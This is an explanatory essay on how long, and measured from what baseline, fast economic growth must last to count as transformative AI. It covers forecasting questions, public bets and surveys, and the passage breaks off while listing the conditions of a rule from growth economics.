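# How long fast economic growth must last to count as transformative AI

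## Why a growth threshold needs a duration and a baseline

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world about as much as the agricultural or the industrial revolution did. That change is hard to measure directly, so researchers often use a growth-based definition, which depends on how fast the world economy grows once the AI is in use. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, put the figure at roughly 20 to 30 percent a year, about ten times the recent rate. This kind of definition is appealing because statistical agencies already publish growth figures and nobody has to settle what counts as intelligence.

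Economies sometimes grow very fast because they are recovering from a recession, a pandemic or a war. Factories reopen and people go back to work, so output jumps. This rebound growth only restores lost output. To exclude it, a threshold of "30 percent a year" needs both a duration requirement (how long the growth must last) and a baseline (the earlier level of output to measure it from), but many writers specify neither.

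### Output, growth and doubling time

Gross world product (GWP) is the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world economy produces in a year, or the sum of every country's real gross domestic product (GDP). In its *World Economic Outlook* (2026), the International Monetary Fund (IMF) put 2025 world output at about $118 trillion at market exchange rates. At purchasing power parity, which counts a haircut the same in Lagos as in Zurich, the total was $210 trillion.

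Adjusting for inflation makes a large difference to measured growth. Between 2020 and 2021, the dollar value of world output rose 14 percent, from $86.2 trillion to $98.4 trillion, but real growth at market exchange rates was 6.5 percent. Higher prices and currency movements made up the rest. Growth in 2021, the second year of the pandemic, would therefore have come within a percentage point of a 15 percent threshold that didn't adjust for inflation.

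The World Bank computes real growth as the percentage change in GDP from the previous year, at constant 2015 prices (Our World in Data, *GDP growth (annual %)*, 2026). So unless a writer specifies otherwise, "growth of 30 percent" means 30 percent more than the previous year, however bad that year was. The World Bank also warns that statisticians who miss improvements in quality will understate growth. This is a particular problem for services, because agencies often estimate their output from wages or the number of employees. The statistics could therefore understate a boom in AI services.

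To compare growth over periods of different lengths, economists use an annualised rate, the yearly rate that would produce the same total change. If output goes from Y₀ to Y₁ over t years, the annualised rate is (Y₁/Y₀)^(1/t) − 1. For periods shorter than a year, this rate can be much higher than the growth that has actually occurred. If output grows 7 percent in a single quarter, the annualised rate is 31 percent, since 1.07⁴ is about 1.31.

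The other common way to express speed is the doubling time. Output that grows at rate g reaches (1 + g)ⁿ times its starting level after n years. Setting that equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives

n = ln 2 / ln(1 + g).

An economy doubles in about 23 years at 3 percent annual growth, about 3.8 years at 20 percent, and about 2.6 years at 30 percent. These figures assume that the growth rate stays constant. An economy that grows 30 percent for one year and then 3 percent a year takes almost 16 years to double, so "30 percent growth" and "doubling in under three years" are interchangeable only if the growth lasts.

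### A threshold with two blanks

The best-known version of the 30 percent threshold comes from Tom Davidson's 2021 study for Open Philanthropy. Davidson examined how likely "explosive growth" was by 2100, defining it as growth in gross world product (GWP) of more than 30 percent a year. Thirty percent would be the next tenfold increase in a rough historical pattern. By his figures, annual growth took about 6,000 years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent, and then more than 150 years to reach 3 percent.

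The definition leaves open whether one year of 31 percent growth would be enough, and whether it would matter if the year before had been a catastrophe. The main text and long appendix on objections in *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* (now online under the organisation's new name, Coefficient Giving) don't settle these questions either, though there are hints that favour different answers.

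Davidson's wording suggests that a single year of growth can count as explosive. Using a forecasting model by his colleague David Roodman, fitted to estimates of GWP going back to 10,000 BCE, he reports a median date of 2043 for the "first year of explosive growth", with an 80 percent range from 2034 to 2065. Elsewhere he imagines an economy that automates nearly everything except human care work. Output of other goods soars until care takes up most of spending, and then growth slows again. Davidson still calls the temporary surge explosive growth, so in his usage explosive growth need not be permanent.

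In his own summary of the study, also for Open Philanthropy, he instead asks whether the world economy could grow by 30 percent "each year", doubling every two to three years. That describes growth lasting at least a few years, since a single year at 30 percent falls far short of a doubling.

The definition also lacks a baseline, though Davidson seems to have had one in mind. When he sets out the objection that 30 percent growth is far outside experience, he writes that no country has ever grown faster than 10 percent. Taken literally, this is false. In the annual estimates in Angus Maddison's *The World Economy* (2001), Rwanda's output per head rose 48 percent in 1995, the year after the genocide, and still ended 12 percent below its 1993 level. Most people would exclude that case as a recovery from disaster, and Davidson presumably would too, but excluding it requires a baseline that the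 definition does not contain.

The missing duration and baseline do little harm in the models Davidson was studying. Growth in those models tends to feed on itself and speed up, so a first year above 30 percent normally leads to more of them, and it hardly matters whether the rule requires one year or five. The omissions matter when someone has to apply the threshold to real statistics. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, still describes explosive growth as GWP growth "north of 30% per year", without specifying a duration or baseline.

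### Rate, window and baseline

Every growth-based definition of transformative AI involves three choices, even if its author doesn't notice them. The rate is how fast output must grow, the window is the period over which growth is measured, and the baseline is the starting level of output. Writers argue a lot about the rate, such as whether it should be 20 or 30 percent, but the window and baseline can just as easily change whether growth counts as transformative.

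Take an economy that produces 100 units in its first year, loses 30 percent of its output in a disaster, and then recovers.

| Year | Output | Growth on the year before | Compared with the previous peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | – | – |
| 2 | 70 | −30% | −30% |
| 3 | 91 | +30% | −9% |
| 4 | 100 | +10% | 0% |

In year 3 this economy grows 30 percent, but it is still 9 percent poorer than it was two years earlier, because it lost 30 percent of 100 and then gained only 30 percent of 70. A definition that requires only 30 percent annual growth has to count year 3, even though this isn't the kind of event it was meant to catch. A previous-peak rule removes this false positive by measuring growth from the highest output reached in any earlier year. Under that rule, no year in the table counts as growth.

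A longer window does not automatically exclude recovery from a disaster. Output rises from 70 in year 2 to 100 in year 4, an annualised rate of 19.5 percent. That is just below the lower end of Cotra's range, even though output has only returned to its starting level. Measured from year 1, the annualised rate over three years is zero. The result therefore depends on whether the window starts before the disaster or at its low point.

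Even with a sound baseline, measured growth can depend heavily on the length of the window. Suppose output rises from 100, its previous peak, to 131 in one year, with no disaster beforehand, and then stays at 131. Growth is 31 percent in the first year, but the annualised rate over three years is 9.4 percent. Economists call such a jump a level effect, a one-time rise in output after which growth returns to its old rate. Whether it should count as transformative depends on what the term is for, and people disagree about that.

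Long windows carry the opposite risk of missing a real AI-driven acceleration (a false negative). After four ordinary years at 3 percent, a first year at 30 percent brings the five-year annualised rate to only 7.9 percent. Under a rule that uses a five-year average, growth would not yet look remarkable, even if the acceleration were real and about to continue.

### World growth since 1950

For most of the post-war period, annual growth in world output stayed within a narrow band. Growth rates calculated from Maddison's annual estimates peak at 7.2 percent in 1964, followed by 6.6 percent in 1973 and 6.3 percent in 1955. The slowest year between 1950 and 1988 was 1982, when output still grew by 1.2 percent. World output doubled between 1950 and 1965 and had doubled again by 1984.

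The World Bank's series is similar. Trading Economics' *Full Year GDP Growth*, which republishes it, reports that growth averaged 3.46 percent from 1961 to 2024, with a high of 6.6 percent in 1964 and a low of −2.8 percent in 2020. The two series differ by more than half a point for 1964, as one would expect when statisticians use different base years and country weights, but that difference is negligible next to a threshold of 15 or 30 percent.

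During the pandemic, the world economy followed a milder version of the pattern in the table. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2025) reports that world output fell 2.7 percent in 2020 and rose 6.6 percent in 2021. That made 2021 one of the fastest years of growth since 1950 when measured against the year before. But output in 2021 was only 3.7 percent above its 2019 level, or 1.8 percent annualised over the two years, which is slower than growth in 2019 (3.0 percent) or in any of the three years after 2021 (3.8, 3.5 and 3.3 percent).

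The 2021 rebound was far below the growth thresholds in the AI literature. A threshold of 15 percent is about twice the growth in the best year of Maddison's series, and 30 percent is more than four times it. For a return to its old peak to produce 30 percent growth in a year, world output would first have to fall by 23 percent, more than eight times the drop in 2020. A rebound could therefore cause a false positive at the world level only after a catastrophe with no precedent in the post-1950 record. Growth varies much more in single countries than in the world total, where booms in some places partly offset slumps in others.

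Sustained growth at the threshold would be even further from anything in the historical record. Three years of growth at 30 percent a year would multiply world output by 2.2, an increase that took 21 years starting in 1965. In its 2026 projections, the IMF expects world output to grow 2.4 percent in 2031, measured at market exchange rates.

Some forecasters expect the old record to fall. In *What will the maximum world real GDP growth in percentage points be*, the forecasting site Metaculus asks its users about the fastest single year of the 21st century. In August 2026 the estimate from 52 forecasters was 11.3 percent, with a range of 7.21 to 28.9 percent. The question's title sets a one-year window but no baseline, so going by the title alone, the highest growth figure could come from a recovery after a large enough crash.

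### Three ways to fill the blanks

Writers who do fill in the window and the baseline mostly choose one of three rules.

- **One year above the previous peak:** a single year is enough, provided output beats the highest earlier year by the full margin, as when Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), require annual GWP above 130 percent of its previous maximum so as to exclude a crash and quick recovery.
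- **Several years of fast growth:** growth must stay high over a stated number of years, either on average or in every year of an unbroken run.
- **A completed doubling:** world output must actually reach twice its starting level within a stated number of years.

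## The view that one year above the previous peak is enough

Cautious writers require several years of fast growth because a single fast year might be a recovery or a fluke. Supporters of the one-year rule reply that further years of confirmation are unnecessary for the world as a whole at thresholds this high. World output hasn't grown by much more than 7 percent in any year since 1950, so a year at 15 or 30 percent above every earlier level would have no precedent.

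The size of the world economy makes a fluke unlikely. Oil discoveries and building booms can raise a small country's output by a third, but they barely change the world total. Suppose an economy as large as the United States, about a quarter of world output at market exchange rates, doubled in one year while everyone else grew at 3 percent. GWP would rise by about 27 percent, still short of the 30 percent threshold. Apart from a recovery from a global catastrophe, which the previous-peak rule excludes, it is hard to think of anything but a very general new technology that could raise output that much in most of the world's economies at once.

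A one-year rule also gives an earlier answer. Even at 30 percent growth a year, the world economy would take more than two and a half years to double, and a rule that requires a doubling would then have to wait for the statistics. A one-year rule needs only the first qualifying annual figure. This suits bettors, who want to be paid promptly, but it matters more to anyone who wants the definition to work as a warning, since a warning is not much use once the economy has already doubled.

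### How the previous-peak rule works

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu give a precise version in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. Write Y for real GWP in a given year and M for the highest annual GWP in any year before it. The year counts as explosive if

Y > 1.3 × M.

In an economy that grows every year, the previous peak, M, is last year's output, so the rule is the same as requiring annual growth above 30 percent. The two differ only after output falls. If last year's output was a fraction d below the peak, growth must exceed 1.3/(1 − d) − 1. That is 33.6 percent after a 2.7 percent drop, as in 2020, and 86 percent after a 30 percent drop.

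The rule makes no difference in normal times and becomes stricter when a rebound is likely. Its drawback is that if an AI boom starts in a slump, none of the growth counts until output passes its previous peak. If output fell from 100 to 70 and AI then raised it by 50 percent in a year, it would reach 105, only 5 percent above the peak. A further year of growth at 31 percent would qualify, so a lasting boom would still count, but later, and the rule would exclude only a boom that stopped before then.

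Erdil and Besiroglu call their definition consistent with Tom Davidson's, although Davidson never wrote a baseline down. They also require the figures to come from statistical agencies that work at least as well as those in today's richest economies, which includes counting new kinds of product and sampling often enough. The condition matters because in an economy that changes by a third in a year, an agency that takes several years to add new products to its price indexes would miss much of the growth. But it also means that a year could be explosive by their definition and look unremarkable in the published data, which is awkward for anyone who has bet money on the outcome.

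### Barnett's questions and bets

Several of the questions and bets that use the rule come from Matthew Barnett, a researcher who worked at Epoch AI, but his earliest wording didn't include it. His Metaculus question *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) is about growth of at least 30 percent in any of the 15 years after human-level AI arrives. The title sets a one-year window and mentions no earlier peak. Going by that title, a recovery from a war or pandemic that had cut world output by a quarter would count as a yes. This gap matters because many of the people who expect human-level AI also expect it to make catastrophes more likely.

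By 2023, Barnett was using the previous peak as the baseline. He set up a market on Manifold, a prediction market that runs mostly on play money, on whether GWP in any year before 2043 would exceed 130 percent of the highest figure for any earlier year. *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%* gives the example that if the peak up to the end of 2025 is $100 trillion, GWP in 2026 must exceed $130 trillion. The data must be adjusted for inflation. Barnett names the World Bank, the IMF and the United Nations as the main sources, accepts other highly credible institutions, and reserves the right to reject figures he thinks are unreliable. Versions ending in 2027 and 2035 use the same 130 percent wording.

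Under Barnett's criteria, a figure from any one of those institutions is enough for a yes. Suppose the United States doubled its output in a year while the rest of the world grew 3 percent. The United States makes up about a quarter of world output at market exchange rates but only about a seventh at purchasing power parity, so world output would grow 27 percent by the first measure and about 17 percent by the second. The higher figure would count unless Barnett ruled it out.

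Barnett also bet money on the rule. The economist Bryan Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet* gives the terms of two bets from the summer of 2023. Ted Sanders pays Barnett if, by 1 January 2043, real GWP "exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak value for any single year", or if world primary energy consumption does the same. Otherwise Barnett pays Sanders. Sanders stakes $4,000 and Barnett $1,000, both held as notional shares in a fund that tracks the American stock market, at the price of 1 July 2023. Caplan's own bet with Barnett has the same deadline but only the GWP condition. Caplan stakes $2,000 and Barnett $500 in the same kind of shares, and the bet lapses if either man dies before it is settled.

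Caplan explains that the bet uses an unusual currency because, if Barnett is right, $2,000 in plain dollars will be a trivial sum by 2043. The two men disagree about nearly everything else. Barnett expects AI workers to multiply far faster than people can, because software is easy to copy, and expects the growing workforce to improve the AI as it goes. Caplan expects a long series of bottlenecks, especially political ones, and asks how GWP is supposed to "more than double in a year" when it takes a decade to collect building permits. The bet requires only a 30 percent rise, to 130 percent of the old peak. Perhaps Caplan was only being rhetorical, but a careless reader could take the required rise to be more than three times as large as it is.

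The energy condition in the Sanders bet gives Barnett a second way to win if an AI boom raises energy use before it raises measured economic output. At the time, Barnett defined transformative AI by three alternative tests: the GWP condition, the energy condition, and fewer than one billion humans remaining alive. The third test covers an AI that kills most of humanity, which would change the world at least as much as the steam engine did but would very likely lower GWP, so a growth threshold would miss it.

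Caplan later made a bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who wanted to cover both very fast growth and collapse. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* sets out the terms. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in at least one year by the end of 2044, real GWP is plausibly at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. One year is enough here too, but because the baseline is fixed at 2024, that year has to follow a long period of growth (fourfold in 20 years is 7.2 percent annualised) or a collapse. Nineteen years of 3 percent growth and one of 30 percent would leave world output at about 2.3 times its 2024 level, so Karnofsky would lose, whereas Barnett would win his bet if the 30 percent year came before his deadline.

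The Karnofsky bet also differs in how the parties measure output. Caplan, who is both a party to the bet and its judge, has promised to count production that official statistics leave out, such as things autonomous AIs build in outer space for their own purposes.

### Thresholds of 15, 25 and 30 percent in forecasting questions

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the four-month Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 experts and 80 forecasters with strong track records debated long-run risks and estimated their probability. One question, according to a post Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, was whether world real GDP in any year by 2100 would exceed "115% of the highest GDP reported in any full prior year".

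The word "full" rules out comparison with a part-year figure. "Reported" means that the baseline is the figure agencies published, whereas Karnofsky's GWP is conceptual. The 15 percent threshold is half of Barnett's, which slightly weakens the argument from precedent, but no year on record comes close to 15 percent either.

In a survey after the tournament, the organisers used the same criterion to define transformative AI, as "any scenario" in which world output passed the 115 percent mark. This is the purest form of the one-year view, because it makes the fast year the meaning of the term rather than a sign of transformative AI. Read literally, the definition doesn't require any AI, so cheap fusion power would qualify if it could produce a year of 15 percent growth. The respondents don't seem to have treated the two wordings as equivalent, since the median forecasts were higher for "transformative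 AI" by 2070 than for the growth figure alone by 2100, even though the later date allows thirty more years for the same event.

Two Metaculus questions include the previous-peak rule in their titles. One is about the year in which world real GDP will "first exceed 130% of its highest level from any previous year". In the other, forecasters estimate how long before or after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do intellectual work at a human level) world real GDP will be "25% higher than every previous year for the first time". The second question allows negative answers, so forecasters can predict that the fast year will come before the AI. Metaculus also has a question on Caplan's bet, *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* (2024), whose title repeats the bet's wording. Forecasters have favoured Caplan on that question.

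The 25 percent figure is the midpoint of Ajeya Cotra's range of 20 to 30 percent, and the Metaculus user nostramus quotes her definition in the question's background. Cotra reasoned by analogy with the Industrial Revolution, over which growth in gross world product rose from about 0.1 percent a year to about 1 percent. AI with a comparable effect, she argued, should multiply today's growth of 2 to 3 percent by ten. She also said that the world economy would then more than double within four years of the AI's development.

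The question differs from that passage in two ways. Cotra was describing what the software would do if people used it everywhere it was profitable, while a forecasting question has to go by what the economy actually does. She was also describing a new rate of growth, which would result in a doubling, while the question title is satisfied by the first year. Substituting a single year for the new rate is harmless for a forecaster who thinks one such year would almost certainly lead to more, but for anyone else it makes the question about something different from what Cotra described.

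### The August 2026 bet

The most carefully written example, *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), concerns one country and records the terms that five people agreed on X in mid-August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on fast growth, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each. The economist Benjamin Moll staked $40,000 against it, and Andrew Ho staked $200,000. The totals are $60,000 and $240,000, or odds of four to one, so the fast-growth side breaks even on average if its chance of winning is 20 percent.

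The bet is on real GDP per person in the United States. The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter through the end of 2033, that figure is at least 15 percent above its previous peak, defined as the highest figure for any quarter up to and including the one a year earlier. For example, the figure for the third quarter of 2031 would be compared with the highest figure up to and including the third quarter of 2030.

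The cut-off at Q − 4 makes this a one-year rule. If the peak could fall in any quarter before Q, output per person would have to rise 15 percent in a single quarter, an annualised rate of 75 percent. Leaving out the three quarters before Q gives the economy a year to grow that much. Because the comparison includes Q − 4, output per person must also be at least 15 percent higher than a year earlier to qualify.

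Moll proposed a bet on 14 August, and MacAskill offered terms the same day. On 15 August Moll added the protection against rebounds, a clause that measures growth from the earlier peak so that a bounce like the one after Covid wouldn't count. MacAskill then added a clause that limits the population figure to human beings, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. Moll announced the final agreement later that day. Without these clauses, Moll would have lost money if a sharp recovery had followed a recession, and MacAskill could have lost an otherwise winning bet if the population figure had included millions of AI workers.

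The bet uses data from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the American national accounts. It settles as soon as any BEA release shows a qualifying quarter, and later revisions don't reopen it. But if a release shows growth of 14.5 to 15.5 percent over the peak, the parties wait for the BEA's third estimate for that quarter. Moll and Ho win if no quarter has qualified when the BEA first publishes its estimate for the end of 2033, probably in early 2034. If the result is disputed or the BEA abandons the series, a neutral arbiter decides the outcome.

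These terms lean slightly towards the fast-growth side, because one quarter's figure in a single release can win it the bet. A first estimate of 16 percent wins at once, even if the BEA cuts it to 13 percent a few months later, while a first estimate of 13 percent can still become a win if a later release raises it far enough before the bet has settled. This probably won't matter with a threshold so far from normal growth, but a one-year rule has to deal with such revisions and a ten-year average mostly doesn't.

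MacAskill is betting against Moll, and Albanie and Cohen are each betting separately against Ho. All amounts are indexed to consumer prices. If MacAskill wins, Moll sends the $40,000 to a charity working on AI safety or related risks. Nobody has put money in escrow.

*A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, sides with Moll but accepts that the disagreement is genuine. A few weeks later, Moll and the economist Alex Imas argued in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026) that growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and that 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving very rapidly and the economy to respond with long delays. The two sides disagree sharply about what will happen, but they took only a couple of days to agree on how to measure it, which is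 decent evidence that the previous-peak rule is a fair way to settle an argument.

A year of growth above the previous peak in a single country is weaker evidence about transformative AI in general, because the argument from precedent applies less well to one country than to the world. The United States, for example, grew faster than 15 percent a year while mobilising for the Second World War.

### What counts as one year

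The August 2026 bet compares a quarter with quarters at least a year earlier, while Barnett's markets compare one calendar year with another. This difference can determine whether a boom counts.

Suppose world output is flat at an annual rate of 100, rises in a straight line to 130 between mid-2030 and mid-2031, and then stays flat. A rolling rule, which compares output on any date with output four quarters earlier, gives growth of 30 percent in mid-2031. Calendar-year figures smooth out the rise because they average output over twelve months. Output averages 100 in the first half of 2030 and 107.5 in the second, or 103.75 for the year. In 2031 it averages 122.5 in the first half and 130 in the second, or 126.25 for the year.

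| Calendar year | Average output | Growth on the previous peak |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 100 | 0% |
| 2030 | 103.75 | 3.75% |
| 2031 | 126.25 | 21.7% |
| 2032 | 130 | 3.0% |

Output has risen 30 percent in twelve months, but growth between calendar years stays well below a 30 percent threshold. If the climb begins on 1 January, the annual figures show growth of 15 percent in one year and 13 percent in the next. Whatever the starting date, a straight-line climb of this size produces annual growth of at most about 22 percent. Quarterly figures understate the rise less because they average over only three months. The best quarter in this example is 26.25 percent above the same quarter a year earlier.

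Calendar-year growth can reach 30 percent only if output jumps by much more than 30 percent or the fast growth lasts longer than a year. An economy that started growing at a steady 31 percent a year on 1 January 2030 would show growth of only about 15 percent for 2030. The figure for 2031 would show the full 31 percent, after two years of fast growth. The calendar-year version of the one-year rule therefore includes a duration requirement that its users may not have noticed, which partly answers the complaint that one year is too short.

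The August 2026 bet uses a much shorter time frame. If American output per person followed the same path, it would be 18.75 percent above the earlier peak in the first quarter of 2031. The fast-growth side would win as soon as the BEA published that figure, possibly before the rise had ended.

Manifold's *Will the US set a new annual GDP growth rate record high* copies a Metaculus question that changed how long growth had to last. The Metaculus question originally required an annualised quarterly rate above 13.4 percent, which an economy can reach by growing 3.2 percent in three months. An edit in February 2019 changed the requirement to growth of more than 8.7 percent over the preceding year, which one good quarter is much less likely to produce.

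### A jump in output or lasting growth

The parties can't use a single year's figure to distinguish a one-time rise in the level of output from a lasting acceleration in growth, however carefully they define the year, and the previous-peak rule treats the two alike.

Erdil and Besiroglu accept this openly. One of their three arguments for explosive growth is that AI could cause a temporary surge large enough to clear the threshold, even if long-run growth never changed. They illustrate it with a simple model in which output depends on many tasks that complement one another, so that whichever tasks remain scarce hold back the rest. AI makes most of the tasks nearly free. Workers move to the fraction f that still needs them, and output rises by a factor of

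f^((1 − ρ)/ρ),

where ρ is a negative number that describes how badly the scarce tasks hold things up (further below zero is worse). With a tenth of tasks left and ρ at −1, output rises a hundredfold.

A level effect of that size could keep growth fast for many years. At a steady 30 percent a year, a hundredfold rise in output takes more than 17 years. Erdil and Besiroglu give reasons to expect a smaller rise, mainly that AI won't supply unlimited input even to the tasks it can do. If it supplied only nine times as much as people do now, full automation could raise output at most tenfold, which would take just under nine years at 30 percent. They also concede that adoption could be so slow that growth doesn't reach the threshold in any single year.

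The same formula implies that a one-off rise of 30 percent needs very little automation. With ρ at −1, making about 12 percent of tasks nearly free is enough. The share falls from about 13 percent to 3 percent as ρ goes from −1.2 to −0.14, the range that Erdil and Besiroglu consider plausible. The model is crude and lets workers change jobs without friction. Still, if AI took over an eighth of all tasks within a year and then stalled, a one-year rule with a rolling window would count that as transformative, even though it isn't obviously comparable to the Industrial Revolution.

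Defenders of the rule can reply that a jump of 30 percent in a year would be transformative whatever happened afterwards. It would equal almost nine years of ordinary growth. At the 2025 level of world output, it would add about $35 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year. The change would also affect jobs and incomes. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the effects of AI up to 2030, and growth reaches 15 percent a year only in its "extreme" scenario. By then AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, labour's share of income has dropped from 60 to 45 percent, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Workers and governments living through a year like that would recognise an enormous change without waiting for the following year's figures.

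The reply works if "transformative" means large and sudden. It works less well for Cotra's meaning, an impact as profound as that of the Industrial Revolution, because the Industrial Revolution mattered so much by permanently raising growth. Moll and Imas recommend thinking about how rich people will be in 15 years before thinking about growth rates. By their arithmetic, an economy that grows 30 percent in one year and 2 percent in each of the next 14 ends up 72 percent richer. An economy that grows 4.7 percent every year ends up twice as rich as it started, but it would not meet a one-year threshold of 15 or 30 percent.

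## The view that fast growth must hold over several years

The main reason to require several years of fast growth is that, in a single year's growth figure, a one-time jump in output can look the same as a lasting acceleration.

In economic theory, faster growth can be temporary or permanent. *Growth Accelerations* (Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik, 2004) outlines what happens when an economy's fundamentals, such as its policies, permanently improve. In the neoclassical model, growth speeds up and then gradually returns to its old rate as the economy settles onto a higher path, which is called a level effect. In endogenous growth models, where the economy generates its own technical progress, growth stays faster permanently. AI could plausibly do either. If it takes over a batch of tasks and then stops improving, the result is a level effect, but if it also speeds up the research that produces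 better technology, the faster growth could last.

Growth figures are also noisy. Droughts, strikes and oil prices push a single year's growth away from the trend, and statisticians later revise their first estimates. Measuring growth over a longer period reduces both effects. If an agency overstates the latest level of output by 3 percent, one-year growth comes out about 3 percentage points too high, but annualised growth over ten years is only about 0.3 points too high.

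### An average or an unbroken run

"Several years of fast growth" can mean that average growth over the period exceeds the threshold, or that growth exceeds it in every year. With a threshold of 20 percent, for example, an economy that grows 60, 5 and 30 percent in successive years would meet the first definition but not the second.

| Year | Growth | Output (100 at the start) | Annualised rate since the start |
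|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 160 | 60% |
| 2 | 5% | 168 | 29.6% |
| 3 | 30% | 218.4 | 29.7% |

With a threshold of 25 percent, this economy passes an average rule but fails an every-year rule because of its second year. With a threshold of 30 percent, it passes the average rule if the average is the simple mean of the three growth rates (31.7 percent), but fails if it is the annualised rate (29.7 percent). The simple mean overstates growth in volatile economies. If output doubles one year and halves the next, the mean growth rate is 25 percent even though output is back where it started. Anyone setting an average rule should therefore specify the kind of average, preferably the annualised rate.

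A single year of very fast growth can also satisfy an average rule. An economy that grew 120 percent in one year and not at all in the next two would average 30 percent a year over the three. The every-year rule excludes that case, but under it one bad harvest or one error in a price index in the middle of a real boom would restart the count.

No well-known definition of transformative AI or prominent forecasting question seems to require fast growth in every year of a multi-year period. The closest is Davidson's phrase about the world economy growing by 30 percent "each year", but he was describing a scenario, not writing resolution criteria. Forecasting questions about several years of growth tend to use averages.

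One example is Metaculus' *When will the 10-year average Gross World Product growth rate exceed 6%?* (2020). In June 2025, the median date among its 36 forecasters was December 2052. They gave a 25 percent chance of a date before the end of 2037 and a 20 percent chance of one after 2170. The median had been November 2055 in January 2025. For Metaculus' *When will the 10-year average Gross World Product growth rate exceed 10%?* (2020), the median in January 2025 was 2072, with a 34 percent chance of a date after 2170.

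Although these thresholds are well below 30 percent, average growth of 6 percent over ten years multiplies output by 1.8, and 10 percent multiplies it by 2.6. By comparison, world output took 15 years to double after 1950, growing by an average of 4.7 percent a year. But a boom of two or three years could be enough to meet the thresholds, even if growth then fell back to 3 percent. Two years at 30 percent and eight at 3 percent give an annualised rate of 7.9 percent, enough for the 6 percent question. A third year at 30 percent, in place of one at 3 percent, would be enough for the 10 percent question.

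A newer Metaculus question, *Five years after AGI, what will be the world's real average annual GDP growth?* (2024), had a median forecast of 9.4 percent in June 2025, with quartiles of 3.9 and 23.3 percent. The title could refer to average growth over the five years after artificial general intelligence arrives or to the growth rate at the end of those five years. If growth were accelerating, the second could be far higher than the first.

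### Five-year averages in a survey of economists

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) report much more detailed forecasts of multi-year growth. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy organisations), 38 "superforecasters" with unusually accurate records, and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3 percent of the experts they contacted finished it. The economists who finished were younger and more likely to be European than the pool as a whole, so the researchers reweighted the economists' answers by experience and region.

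In the growth question, respondents forecast the "annualized change, in percent, in the real Gross Domestic Product (GDP)" of the United States from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030, and from the start of 2045 to the start of 2050. Those who expect human economic activity to stop should enter −100 percent. Each period lasts five years, and the baseline is output at its start, whether or not that was a peak.

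Respondents gave one overall forecast, and others that assumed slow, moderate or rapid progress in AI by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and matches them on cost and reliability. Economists gave that scenario a 14 percent chance on average. The median growth forecasts are below.

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
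|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Even if AI can do most things better than people by 2030, no group's median forecast reaches 6 percent annual growth, let alone 30. For comparison, the American economy grew 4.06 percent a year from 1951 to 1973. Economists are unsure about growth in the rapid scenario. Their typical range (10th to 90th percentile) is 1.2 to 5.5 percent for the first period and 1.0 to 7.0 percent for the second. In written explanations, they often pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to show up in productivity.

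These forecasts are five-year averages, so they don't rule out a single year of explosive growth. The rapid scenario describes AI at the end of 2030, but the first five-year window ends at the beginning of that year. Suppose American growth stayed at 2.4 percent for four years and then rose to 15 percent in 2029. Growth over the five years would average 4.8 percent a year, which is within the economists' range. One superforecaster made roughly this point, expecting unprecedented growth in the rapid scenario but a lower average because of slower early years.

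The later window, 2045–2049, leaves out everything from 2030 to 2044. If AI tripled the size of the economy in the 2030s and then added nothing further, growth in the later window would look ordinary. At least one economist in the survey expected something similar on a smaller scale, writing that by then "the level effect of AI would have mostly worked out". To project the level of GDP in 2050, Karger and colleagues fill the gap by assuming that growth changes in a straight line from the first forecast to the second. That gives $54.7 trillion under rapid progress and $43.7 trillion overall, but it assumes there is no boom in between.

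The survey also gives little information about how much probability respondents put on extreme growth. To show the full spread of opinion, the researchers fitted a distribution to each person's answers and pooled the results, with a cap at 10 percent so that a few extreme forecasts wouldn't dominate the measured disagreement. The 90th percentile for AI experts reaches the cap in both periods, and some experts forecast growth well above it. The pooled distributions don't distinguish a forecast of 11 percent from one of 40 percent. The cap doesn't affect the medians in the table, which come from a separate calculation.

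The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, reports that some economists doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has. An economist with this doubt can still expect a single year of double-digit growth, and so might bet on transformative AI under a one-year rule and against it under a five-year rule.

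### The eight-year rule from growth economics

Because growth in poor countries is erratic, development economists had to separate real accelerations from flukes long before anyone asked how long AI-driven growth must last. Researchers who want to know what starts a growth miracle first need a list of miracles. The list by Hausmann and colleagues became the standard one, and their rule specifies everything that a growth threshold alone leaves undefined.

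Write y(t) for GDP per person in year t. The growth rate from t to t + n, written g(t, t + n), is the slope of the straight line that best fits the logarithm of output over those years:

ln y(t + i) = a + g(t, t + n) × i, for i = 0, 1, …, n.

They set n to 7, so each line runs through eight annual figures. An acceleration can start in year t if it meets three conditions:

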